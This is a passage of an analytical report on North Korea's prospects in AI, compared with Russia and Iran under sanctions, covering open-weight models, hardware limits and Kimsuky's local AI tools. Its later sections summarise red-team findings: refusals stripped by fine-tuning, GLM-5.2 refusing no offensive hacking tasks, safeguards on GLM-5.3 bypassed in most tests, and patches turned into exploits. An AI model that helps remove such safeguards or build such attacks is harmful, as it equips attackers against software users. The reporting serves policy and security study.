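A second round of talks drew more attention but had less substance. The two countries' education ministers met in Pyongyang on 19 October and agreed to expand exchanges in AI, according to *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026). The Russian ministry said only that the ministers discussed sharing experience in AI and in children's upbringing, and confirmed that they wanted to keep cooperating, according to Kommersant's *Россия и КНДР договорились развивать сотрудничество в сфере образования* (2026). North Korean state media did not mention AI, as The Korea Herald's *N. Korea, Russia discuss ways to expand exchanges in education* (2026)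 shows, and reported the signing of a document about a Russian education centre at a teacher-training university. The Russian ministry involved runs schools, while a separate one handles universities, so the talks about AI may have been about its use in classrooms.

The September agreements matter more. Novosibirsk and St Petersburg have strong mathematics departments, and a North Korean doctoral student at either would have Russian colleagues to consult and probably better hardware than the one to four old graphics cards that North Korean papers describe. Russia could defend a joint project under Resolution 2321 by deciding that the project won't help the weapons programmes, though it is unclear whether Moscow notifies the sanctions committee. How much AI the students will learn is even less clear, because Russia is also short of GPUs.

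### Foreign teachers and foreign employers

Rich countries that lack AI researchers hire them from abroad. North Korea has stolen enough money to pay good salaries, but the UN ban on teaching still applies to foreign specialists in Pyongyang, and their own governments may prosecute them. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, spoke about cryptocurrency at a conference there in 2019. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate American sanctions, and a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison, although his lawyers argued that anyone could have found the material online. A researcher who moved to Pyongyang would also have few chips to work with and would be unlikely to get another job in the West.

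The Pyongyang University of Science and Technology opened in 2010 with money from foreign Christians. Foreign volunteers, many of them American, taught there in English. The American teachers had to leave in 2017, when the US government barred its citizens from travelling to North Korea.

North Korea can still place its own people in foreign companies if they hide their identities. Its IT workers do this mainly for the pay, but 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (February 2026) argues that some also seek out AI jobs, which give them training and access to proprietary technology. The article describes one worker who had built a relationship with a recruiter in Florida and got an interview with an organisation focused on AI. During the interview, the worker pasted the live subtitles into a language model and used its answers. About 20 other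 companies expressed interest in the worker that same day, all offering roles tied to AI development.

This anecdote is weak evidence that North Korea is acquiring AI expertise. It comes from an investigator's unpublished notes. 38 North does not report that any of the companies hired the worker, and recruiters contact many people they never employ. The worker's use of a model to answer the technical questions also suggests limited knowledge of the subject, since an expert would have less need for one. The 20 AI jobs do not imply an order from Pyongyang, because companies everywhere were advertising such jobs in 2025, and someone who applied for whatever paid well would have come across many of them.

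What a worker could learn depends on the job. Much of what companies call AI development is connecting their software to a model that another company trained. That work teaches a programmer how to use language models, which has some value for North Korea, but it teaches little about how to make them. A job on a team that trains models would be worth far more, because the worker could read the team's code, see which experiments had failed and practise on its GPUs.

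IT workers could pass that knowledge back to North Korea. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that IT workers copy confidential data and intellectual property from their employers. According to the MSMT, the ruling party's Science and Education Department controls some groups of IT workers. The academy that develops North Korea's weapons had its own group in Laos, part of which later moved to China. But none of these accounts shows a technique passing from a foreign employer into a North Korean model or paper. Most IT workers are there to earn money, often in several jobs at once, which leaves little time for study. They probably bring back secrets less often than ordinary professional practices, such as how a modern software team tests its code or rents computing power.

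### Talent without practice

A programmer in Seoul who graduated from Kim Chaek University before defecting told NK Insider, "They have the talent and can develop it." The programmer said the country lacks international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware. Two of these three are about contact with the outside world, although people sometimes cite the programmer as saying that North Korea needs only machines.

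North Korea's hackers show what its graduates can do when they can work online and practise on real targets. The MSMT judges the country's hacking force to be nearly as sophisticated as those of China and Russia. The hackers are recruited from the same small group of gifted students as the staff of the AI laboratories, but they need little more than a laptop and a good connection to practise, and they soon find out whether an attack has worked. Engineers need far more hardware to practise training large models. Meta's engineers learned to cope with constant breakdowns by working with thousands of GPUs.

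Much of North Korea's shortage of know-how in large models comes from its shortage of machines, and a delivery of chips would not end it immediately. DeepSeek's parent company had its A100s by October 2022, but DeepSeek did not release V3 until more than two years later. Its engineers spent that time among some of the most active AI companies in the world. A North Korean team with the same chips would probably take longer, even if its members were just as clever.

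Isolation harms smaller projects less, such as the language model for reading handwriting. MLex dates North Korea's work on lightweight algorithms to the late 1990s, so the country's researchers have had decades to get used to poor equipment. Someone who can develop such algorithms can very likely fine-tune a downloaded model using its public documentation.

North Korea's AI laboratories may have more trouble keeping specialists than finding them. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in a single operation. A chatbot for science students will not earn nearly as much, so a government short of foreign currency has a strong incentive to assign its best programmers to hacking first.

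## How far have Russia and Iran got under sanctions?

Russia and Iran are also under heavy sanctions, but both have more money, more engineers and much more contact with the outside world than North Korea. Their progress is therefore a rough guide to the most North Korea could expect to achieve on its own.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Taiwan cut Russia off from advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The UN has imposed no sanctions on Russia, because Russia can veto them. The United States has sanctioned Iran for most of the time since 1979. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause of the 2015 nuclear agreement that restores them. Russia and China don't recognise their return.

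### GigaChat

Russia's strongest home-trained models come from Sber, the state-controlled bank that is the country's largest lender. *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Sber presented GigaChat 4, which has 708 billion weights, in Moscow on 26 November 2026. Anyone may download it and use it commercially. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release for Sber, describes an agent that can work in the background for several hours and take more than a hundred steps. Sber gives GigaChat 4 a score of 87 for general tasks, level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 86 for conversation in Russian, where Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 gets 82. The comparison covers five open-weight models, four of them Chinese, and none of the leading closed ones. Sber would surely have mentioned it if GigaChat 4 had matched a closed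 American model.

Sber published more detail about the previous version in Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the notes that accompany the download.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
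| Average of 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

The average slightly overstates GigaChat's ability, because at least six of the 15 tests are in Russian. Sber also compared it with DeepSeek V3.2, a model from late 2025, when DeepSeek had already released its V4 generation. Leading American models passed 70 per cent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified in 2025. *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that Russian industry leaders put their country about six months behind its competitors. That is believable for the gap with China's free models, but the gap with the frontier looks more like a year or longer, at least in programming.

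Sources disagree about whether Sber trained these models from scratch. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Russian companies can fine-tune models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch, and repeats reports that Sber's products adapt Chinese ones. Sber says GigaChat 3 Ultra was "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on Sber's own text. Sber's account is more convincing. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion weights to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, and version 3.5 uses an attention design of Sber's own, so neither can be a simple copy of DeepSeek's weights. Sber has also published copies of version 3.5 saved partway through training, which let outsiders follow how the model changed.

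Training GigaChat 3 Ultra probably took a modest amount of computing power. The model uses 36 billion weights for each token. If it was trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, its training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two months on 2,000 chips like DeepSeek's. Sber seems to have done in 2025 roughly what DeepSeek did in 2024, using a design that DeepSeek had published. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 30 times as much computing, and nothing Sber has released suggests that it has attempted one.

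### Adapting Chinese models

Most other Russian developers start from someone else's weights. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) describes tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, which found that the main models of the search company Yandex, T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries were built on Qwen. GigaChat was the only exception. Yandex acknowledges in its documentation that it started Alice AI, its flagship, from Qwen's weights, which it says takes about a tenth of the time that starting from random weights would. T-Bank says it saves up to 90 per cent of the cost this way, according to The Russia Program.

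Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54 per cent of the tokens on its business cloud, Qwen 21.2 per cent and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent. GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI publishes, processed another 7.5 per cent, so even American models run in Russian data centres despite American sanctions. The dependence is recent. In January 2025, The Moscow Times (2025) cited a Sber technical blog that called Qwen nearly unusable in Russian.

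Russia's parliament acknowledged this in a law it passed in July 2026. The law reserves the label "sovereign" for AI developed entirely by a Russian company, and creates a looser category, "national", for products with foreign open-source parts. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, cites both YandexGPT and GigaChat as evidence that sanctions led to self-reliance. That is hard to accept for Yandex's current flagship. Yandex compares its smaller product, Alice AI LLM Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, also a small model, and reports winning 56 per cent of comparisons on business tasks, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026).

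Using Qwen doesn't prove that a company has no alternative. Developers in countries under no sanctions also use it, because few customers will pay ten times as much for a model built from scratch. But sanctions make relying on Qwen riskier, since Yandex cannot buy chips to train a replacement if Alibaba stops publishing its weights.

Sber has compared the complexity of building one's own foundation model to that of a nuclear or space programme, according to Vedomosti's *Сбербанк назвал открытые ИИ-модели инструментом влияния на мировой рынок* (2026). The bank benefits from making its work sound difficult, and North Korea fits the comparison poorly, since it has built nuclear weapons and launched satellites but shows no sign of having trained a modern language model. A country can make a bomb with its own uranium and 1940s physics, but training a large model takes recent chips that almost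 no country can manufacture.

### Russia's chips

Russia's supercomputers run on Nvidia chips from before the war, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Taiwan's TSMC used to make processors that Russian firms had designed, but it stopped supplying them in 2022. Chinese manufacturers have been unwilling to take over the work because they fear American penalties. Baikal, one of the Russian designers, expects to launch its AI chips around 2029 or 2030.

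Traders in third countries have continued to supply Russia with some Nvidia hardware. Russian companies have bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to an investigation by Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) adds that most of the exporters shipped only once, and an exporter that disappears after one delivery is hard to punish. Some of the goods were unrelated to language models. Investigators found Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras, in the wreckage of Russian weapons.

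The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* puts the price of an advanced GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, before the smugglers' margin. At that price, $108 million would buy about 3,000 GPUs, which could train GigaChat 3 Ultra in under six weeks but would need at least three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The true number of smuggled GPUs may well be higher. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites a supplier's figures showing that grey imports once totalled thousands of servers, and even 1,000 servers with eight such GPUs each would cost well over $200 million. But the same figures show that these imports later fell sharply, and Novaya Gazeta counted only dozens of servers in 2026.

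Russia has looked for other suppliers. German Gref, Sber's chief executive, went to China in May 2026 to ask for its most advanced chips, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive, and China's own customers come first. Kazakhstan may be more useful, because it trades freely with both Russia and the West. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial company, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's new B300 chips, and President Tokayev has invited Sber and Yandex to expand in his country. A new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. No one has shown that Sber or Yandex rents Nvidia chips in Kazakhstan. Euronews' *США ограничат доступ Китая, России и Ирана к передовым ИИ‑чипам* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington moved to restrict Russian, Chinese and Iranian use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

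Russia would have trouble powering more chips even if it got them. Estimates for all its data centres range from 1.2 to 2.6 gigawatts, while the computers at Colossus 2 alone use nearly one. Utilities around Moscow are refusing new connections. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that hold about 11 per cent of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost 3 per cent of the affected customers' cloud data, and full repairs could take six months.

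### The people who left Russia

In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's staff, had left that year and not come back. He said 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. He had a reason to play down the loss, and even an accurate head count would understate it, because a frontier laboratory depends on a few dozen people. One of The Bell's sources knew several senior members of Yandex's language-model team who had taken jobs abroad, some at OpenAI.

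Companies left Russia too. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands. In 2025 Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) article argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because foreign customers don't want Russian state agencies to have access to their data. Lifting the sanctions would not remove the customers' concern. Carnegie also describes GigaChat as a niche product, made mainly for the Russian state sector.

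### Iran's national platform

In March 2025 Iran unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform, which Sharif University of Technology, the country's leading engineering school, had helped to develop. The designers wanted it to keep working when the internet fails, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025). The Iranian government often causes such failures itself by cutting off foreign connections during protests and wars. Hamidreza Rabiei, who leads the project, said the platform uses no services from foreign platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*. But its models can still come from abroad. The same officials described the platform as based on open-source technology, and *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, from the Iranian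 government body CISTC, describes the strategy as using and localising successful global models. Iranian companies also adapt foreign models, as the Tehran company Part AI did with Meta's Llama 3 to make Dorna, a Persian model released in 2024.

Iran's hardware is harder to assess. When Vice President Hossein Afshin announced the country's first GPU data centre, it was unclear which chips it would use, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system*. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reported that Afshin later said the state had bought the equipment and would have every GPU running by late September 2025, with perhaps a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". Israel and the United States had bombed Iran that June. Officials also promised to open the platform to the public by March 2026. These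 promises are poor evidence of a working cluster, and no Iranian model ranks near the top of the international rankings.

American cloud companies are allowed to sell Iranians little beyond communication tools. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in Iran, so Iranians who want to use them have to disguise their location. In 2023 the United States also blacklisted ArvanCloud, a large Iranian cloud provider, for helping the state build a domestic internet it can control.

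Iran can also buy the results of other people's AI. Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, used 16 Nvidia A800s, two servers' worth, to train software that spots military equipment (Shilov, 2026, *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*). It later sold Iran a satellite, which Tehran used to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. It is unclear whether the software came with the satellite, but a friendly supplier can be more useful to an army than a national chatbot.

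Many of the engineers Iran trains leave the country. More than 12,000 Iranians were studying at American universities in 2023–24, most of them postgraduates, and studies of earlier cohorts found that about nine in ten Iranians who earned American doctorates were still in the United States five years later. Mohammad Norouzi, for example, took his first degree at Sharif University, worked on image generation at Google and then co-founded the AI company Ideogram in Toronto.

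Foreign governments have made it harder for Iranians to study abroad. A 2012 American law denies visas to Iranians who want to study for careers in Iran's nuclear or energy sectors, and in June 2025 President Trump suspended most visas for Iranians. UN Resolution 1737, which came back into force in 2025, calls on states to prevent specialised teaching that could help Iran's nuclear and missile work. Unlike the equivalent rule for North Korea, it doesn't mention computing. These limits may keep some graduates in Iran, but those graduates learn less from foreign laboratories.

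### The three states compared

| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic output | About $2.5 trillion | Under $400 billion | About $30 billion |
| Known AI chips | Pre-war Nvidia clusters and smuggled servers | A national GPU centre of unknown size | Old cards, one to four at a time |
| Specialists | Many, some with experience of large models | Many graduates, much emigration | Able graduates, little practice |
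| Leaving the country | Mostly free | Mostly free, but visas are scarce | Only with the state's permission |
| Main partners | China, Kazakhstan | China, Russia | China, Russia |
| Most advanced known model | GigaChat 4, home-trained | Adaptations of foreign models | Fountain of Wisdom, probably an adaptation |

Money explains less of Russia's advantage over North Korea than the first row suggests. bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 to $2.5 billion. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole more than twice that, $6.3 billion, from Binance in October 2026. Russia is ahead because it bought chips legally until 2022 and has hundreds of traders who can still pass for ordinary importers.

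North Korea loses hardly anyone to emigration, since its border guards may shoot people who try to leave and the state can punish the families of those who succeed. A ministry in Pyongyang can therefore train a programmer at 18 and expect to employ them for life, while Yandex can't count on keeping its best engineer until next year. But Yandex's engineers are worth poaching because they have run large training jobs, read everything their competitors publish and talked to people who do the same work elsewhere. The controls that keep North Korea's specialists in the country also prevent them from getting most of that experience. The freedom to leave also encourages students to take up the subject, and emigrants often go on writing papers or code with former colleagues.

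Russia lost a tenth of its IT workforce in a year and still trained a model on about the scale of DeepSeek-V3. North Korea kept nearly all of its IT workers, but the only language model it is known to have trained from scratch is a scaled-down version of GPT-2. This contrast shows that keeping talented people achieves little when they have neither computing hardware nor colleagues to learn from. Russia's far larger supply of chips accounts for much of the difference, so the comparison can't be used to measure the value of contact with the field.

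Russia has trained a model under sanctions that competes with free Chinese models released several months earlier, but not with frontier models. Iran, with an economy more than ten times the size of North Korea's, has no known model of that standard. Sanctions are only one possible reason why both countries lag. The war in Ukraine drove out many of Russia's specialists, took money that might have gone to data centres and then damaged the data centres. Both governments also harm their own industries, Russia's by frightening off foreign customers and Iran's by switching off the internet. Germany and Japan can buy any chip they like and have no frontier model either, so Russia might well have lacked one even without sanctions.

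These complications matter less for North Korea, which has been under tighter sanctions than Russia for longer and has fewer chips and almost no commercial technology industry. If Sber needed something like 2,000 data-centre GPUs and a published Chinese design to get as far as it did, North Korea is very unlikely to do the same with gaming cards. It could instead download GigaChat 4's weights for free, but at half a byte each they take up about 350 gigabytes, seven times the combined memory of the best four-card machine in North Korea's papers.

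## Can North Korea use freely downloadable models instead of building its own?

Anyone with internet access can download an open-weight model without training anything, opening an account or getting a foreign government's permission. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes about 11 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A North Korean trade official in China could also copy the model onto a portable drive and carry it home. Most North Koreans can't reach the internet, but one person with access can supply the model to every laboratory on the domestic network.

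North Korea has probably used a freely downloadable model already, since its chatbot Fountain of Wisdom looks like an adaptation of a Chinese or American model. How useful such models are to the country depends on how good they are and which of them its computers can run.

### The distance from the best closed models

Analysts usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds when a closed model on public sale first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights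 in November, and it grows each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores earlier with models they don't release, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

Epoch AI measures hacking skill with a separate index of about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The best open-weight model on this index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that it matches the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

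In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found that this open-weight model was less far behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. The model came out in June and matched a closed model from February in hacking and one from the previous December in general ability.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two tests of GLM-5.2. The first has 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. The second is a series of simulated computer networks, in which a model must plan and carry out an entire attack. The attack on one of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert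 about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, then stalled. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than poor hacking. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
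| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best at each date in 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Public questions can leak into a model's training text, and developers can tune their models to them. The analysis is older than the others, so its figures may be out of date, but the reason for the difference still applies.

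A state with no frontier model of its own has little reason to care whether downloadable models lag the best commercial ones by three months or nine. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good as the best model anyone could buy at the start of September 2026, but it is also very large.

### What fits on a graphics card

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into fast memory. The space they need is easy to calculate:

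memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight, and at that precision a model with 30 billion weights takes 60 gigabytes. Users can round the weights to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values for each, and a good rounding method loses little accuracy. The model then takes about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of memory. It would also fit on two of the four Titan XPs that researchers at Kim Il Sung University described in 2022.

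The largest models are far too large for such cards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). A further-trained version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that could hold it |
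|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | One RTX 2070 (8 GB) |
| 30 billion weights | 15 GB | One RTX 3090 (24 GB) or two Titan XPs (24 GB) |
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | A server with eight H100s (640 GB) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,500 GB | A server with eight B300s (about 2,300 GB) |

Speed depends mostly on how fast the machine can read the model's weights, because it has to read them again for every token it writes. An RTX 3090 reads about 940 gigabytes a second, so with 15 gigabytes of weights it can write at most about 60 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. Two Titan XPs would manage about 35 tokens a second.

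Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs. It uses about 104 billion weights for each token, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The machine has to hold all 3 trillion weights but reads only about 52 gigabytes per token. A single user willing to wait could therefore run it without a GPU, on a server with a great deal of ordinary memory. Such memory delivers perhaps 460 gigabytes a second for each processor, enough for about nine tokens a second.

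This speed is adequate for answering questions but very slow for an agent on a long task. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks. Much of that is text the model reads, which is faster to process than text it writes. But if the model wrote even 10 million of those tokens, the attempt would take nearly two weeks on this server. A state with few GPUs can run a very good model slowly, or use a smaller one to get faster results.

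Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough to fit on a consumer GPU were matching the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a North Korean laboratory with one good gaming card is about a year behind on standard tests, instead of three months. The newest card in North Korea's published papers has only 8 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory using that card would be somewhat further behind.

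### One user or a whole country

A machine running a model for several people at once needs memory for each conversation, because it keeps a record of the earlier text to avoid reprocessing it for each new token. In a typical 30-billion-weight design, this record takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or 1 gigabyte for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. An RTX 3090 has 9 gigabytes left after loading the weights, so it can handle about eight such conversations at once. It reads the weights once for the whole group, so each of the eight users waits only slightly longer than a single user would.

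If 100,000 North Korean students had access to this model, and one in a hundred was using it at any moment, the state would need about 125 cards. That is many more than the one to four that the country's best-known researchers have, but a tiny number compared with what training takes. Hackers are a much smaller group, and a dozen cards would be enough even if all 90 recruits reported at Research Center 227 used the model at once.

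Companies with far more hardware run into the same limit. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. North Korea would need to make a serious investment to run a chatbot for all its schools, but not to run a model for one hacking unit.

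North Koreans working abroad don't need the cards, because many companies host open-weight models and sell access by the token, often very cheaply. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either of two Claude models. The user needs an account, but someone banned by one host can use exactly the same model through another, whereas a closed model has only a few sellers.

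### What fine-tuning costs and adds

North Korean engineers may also want to change a model they have downloaded. Suppose they write 10,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each. By the rule for training runs, one pass through these with a 30-billion-weight model takes

6 × 30 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is less than a millionth of the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3. One old gaming card at 15 teraFLOP per second would finish in about a day and a half. A rented data-centre chip like DeepSeek's would take an hour and a half and cost about $3.

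Memory is the bigger obstacle, because ordinary training takes 16 bytes per weight and would need 480 gigabytes for this model. Engineers usually avoid this by freezing the original weights at 4 bits and training a small set of extra ones. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington fine-tuned a 33-billion-weight model this way on a single 24-gigabyte gaming card in under 12 hours. After that, the main requirement is people's time, since somebody has to write or collect the examples and check that the model hasn't become worse at everything else.

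Fine-tuning is good at changing how a model behaves. It could teach a model that writes in South Korean style to use North Korean spelling and official phrases, or to answer in the form of a ministry report. It is a poor way to add knowledge. Researchers at Google and the Technion, an Israeli university, found in 2024 that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning and, as they learn them, make more mistakes on facts they previously got right. An engineer with a large collection of documents would do better to connect the model to a search tool that finds relevant passages and adds them to each question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, requires no further training of the model.

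A malicious user may want to fine-tune a model mainly to remove its refusals, which AISI says is often easy. But the best Chinese models refuse so little that this is hardly necessary. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

With enough resources, further training can improve a model a great deal. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same basic design as Kimi K3, but 字母榜 reports that it scored 312 points higher on a ranking of realistic office work. According to the same report, the share of false statements in its answers to Moonshot's trick questions fell from 23.4 to 8.3 per cent. Moonshot had experienced researchers and many GPUs. A few North Korean engineers with gaming cards could adapt a model to a local purpose, but they are unlikely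 to make it much more capable.

### The models on Kimsuky's server

The best evidence that North Korean hackers run models themselves comes from Genians, a South Korean security company. In August 2026 it published a study of Kimsuky, a Reconnaissance General Bureau hacking group that spies on diplomats, academics, soldiers and others. Genians spent months analysing logs from servers that the group used to control hacked computers. The hackers had also used these servers for their own development work, so the logs contained traces of their interest in AI.

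Genians found signs of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three free programs for running language models on one's own computer. Somebody had run Ollama, not just downloaded it, because the pair of key files it creates when it first starts were present. A database in the GPT4All folder showed that somebody had set up the program's search feature to answer questions from a collection of documents. The logs also listed software for turning recorded speech into text, components for building language models into the hackers' own programs, and Korean tutorials saved from blogs.

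Genians expects Kimsuky to use these tools to sort through stolen files and recordings. This makes sense, because a group that steals thousands of documents needs to find the few that matter, and would rather not upload them to an American company. But the published evidence doesn't show which documents were in the database. It also doesn't identify any model that the hackers ran, the hardware they had or the country the machines were in. All three programs can run small models on an ordinary computer.

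The logs contained no large training datasets and none of the files that fine-tuning produces. Genians concludes that the hackers were still learning how to connect existing AI to their tools. The saved tutorials support this, since an expert wouldn't need a beginner's guide to extracting text from audio. Some press reports overstated the finding. Aaj News' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) describes Kimsuky as building language model tools, but most of what Genians found was other people's software that the hackers had installed or collected.

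No other company has confirmed the discovery. *The Offline Turn*, a Substack analysis by cyberwarrior76, calls it credible but uncorroborated and notes that news agencies said they couldn't verify it independently. Genians sells security software and promotes it in the same study, so it gains from an alarming result. But it also published detailed evidence and volunteered that it had found no sign of training, which would be odd if it wanted to exaggerate. There is also fairly good evidence that the users were North Korean. They repeatedly typed Korean spellings that are standard in the North and wrong in the South, even after going back to correct other errors.

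AI companies can't monitor what Kimsuky does with models on its own machines, but the group still used hosted services too. The logs show its hackers translating Korean questions into English and pasting them into ChatGPT, and using Cursor, a programming tool with built-in AI. Presumably the hosted models were better or easier to use. If the group uses local models for stolen documents and ChatGPT for general questions, AI companies will see only the less harmful part of its work. A fall in the number of North Korean accounts they close would then be poor evidence that North Koreans were using AI less.

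Investigators have other ways to find out. Genians made its discovery by studying the hackers' servers, without help from an AI company. An attack also leaves traces on the victim's computer, whichever model the hackers used to prepare it.

### The dispute over open releases

The debate over publishing powerful models became much more heated in August 2026. Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

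Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they grant that defenders can use the model too. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested earlier Chinese models. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

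AISI adds that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights can no longer withdraw the model.

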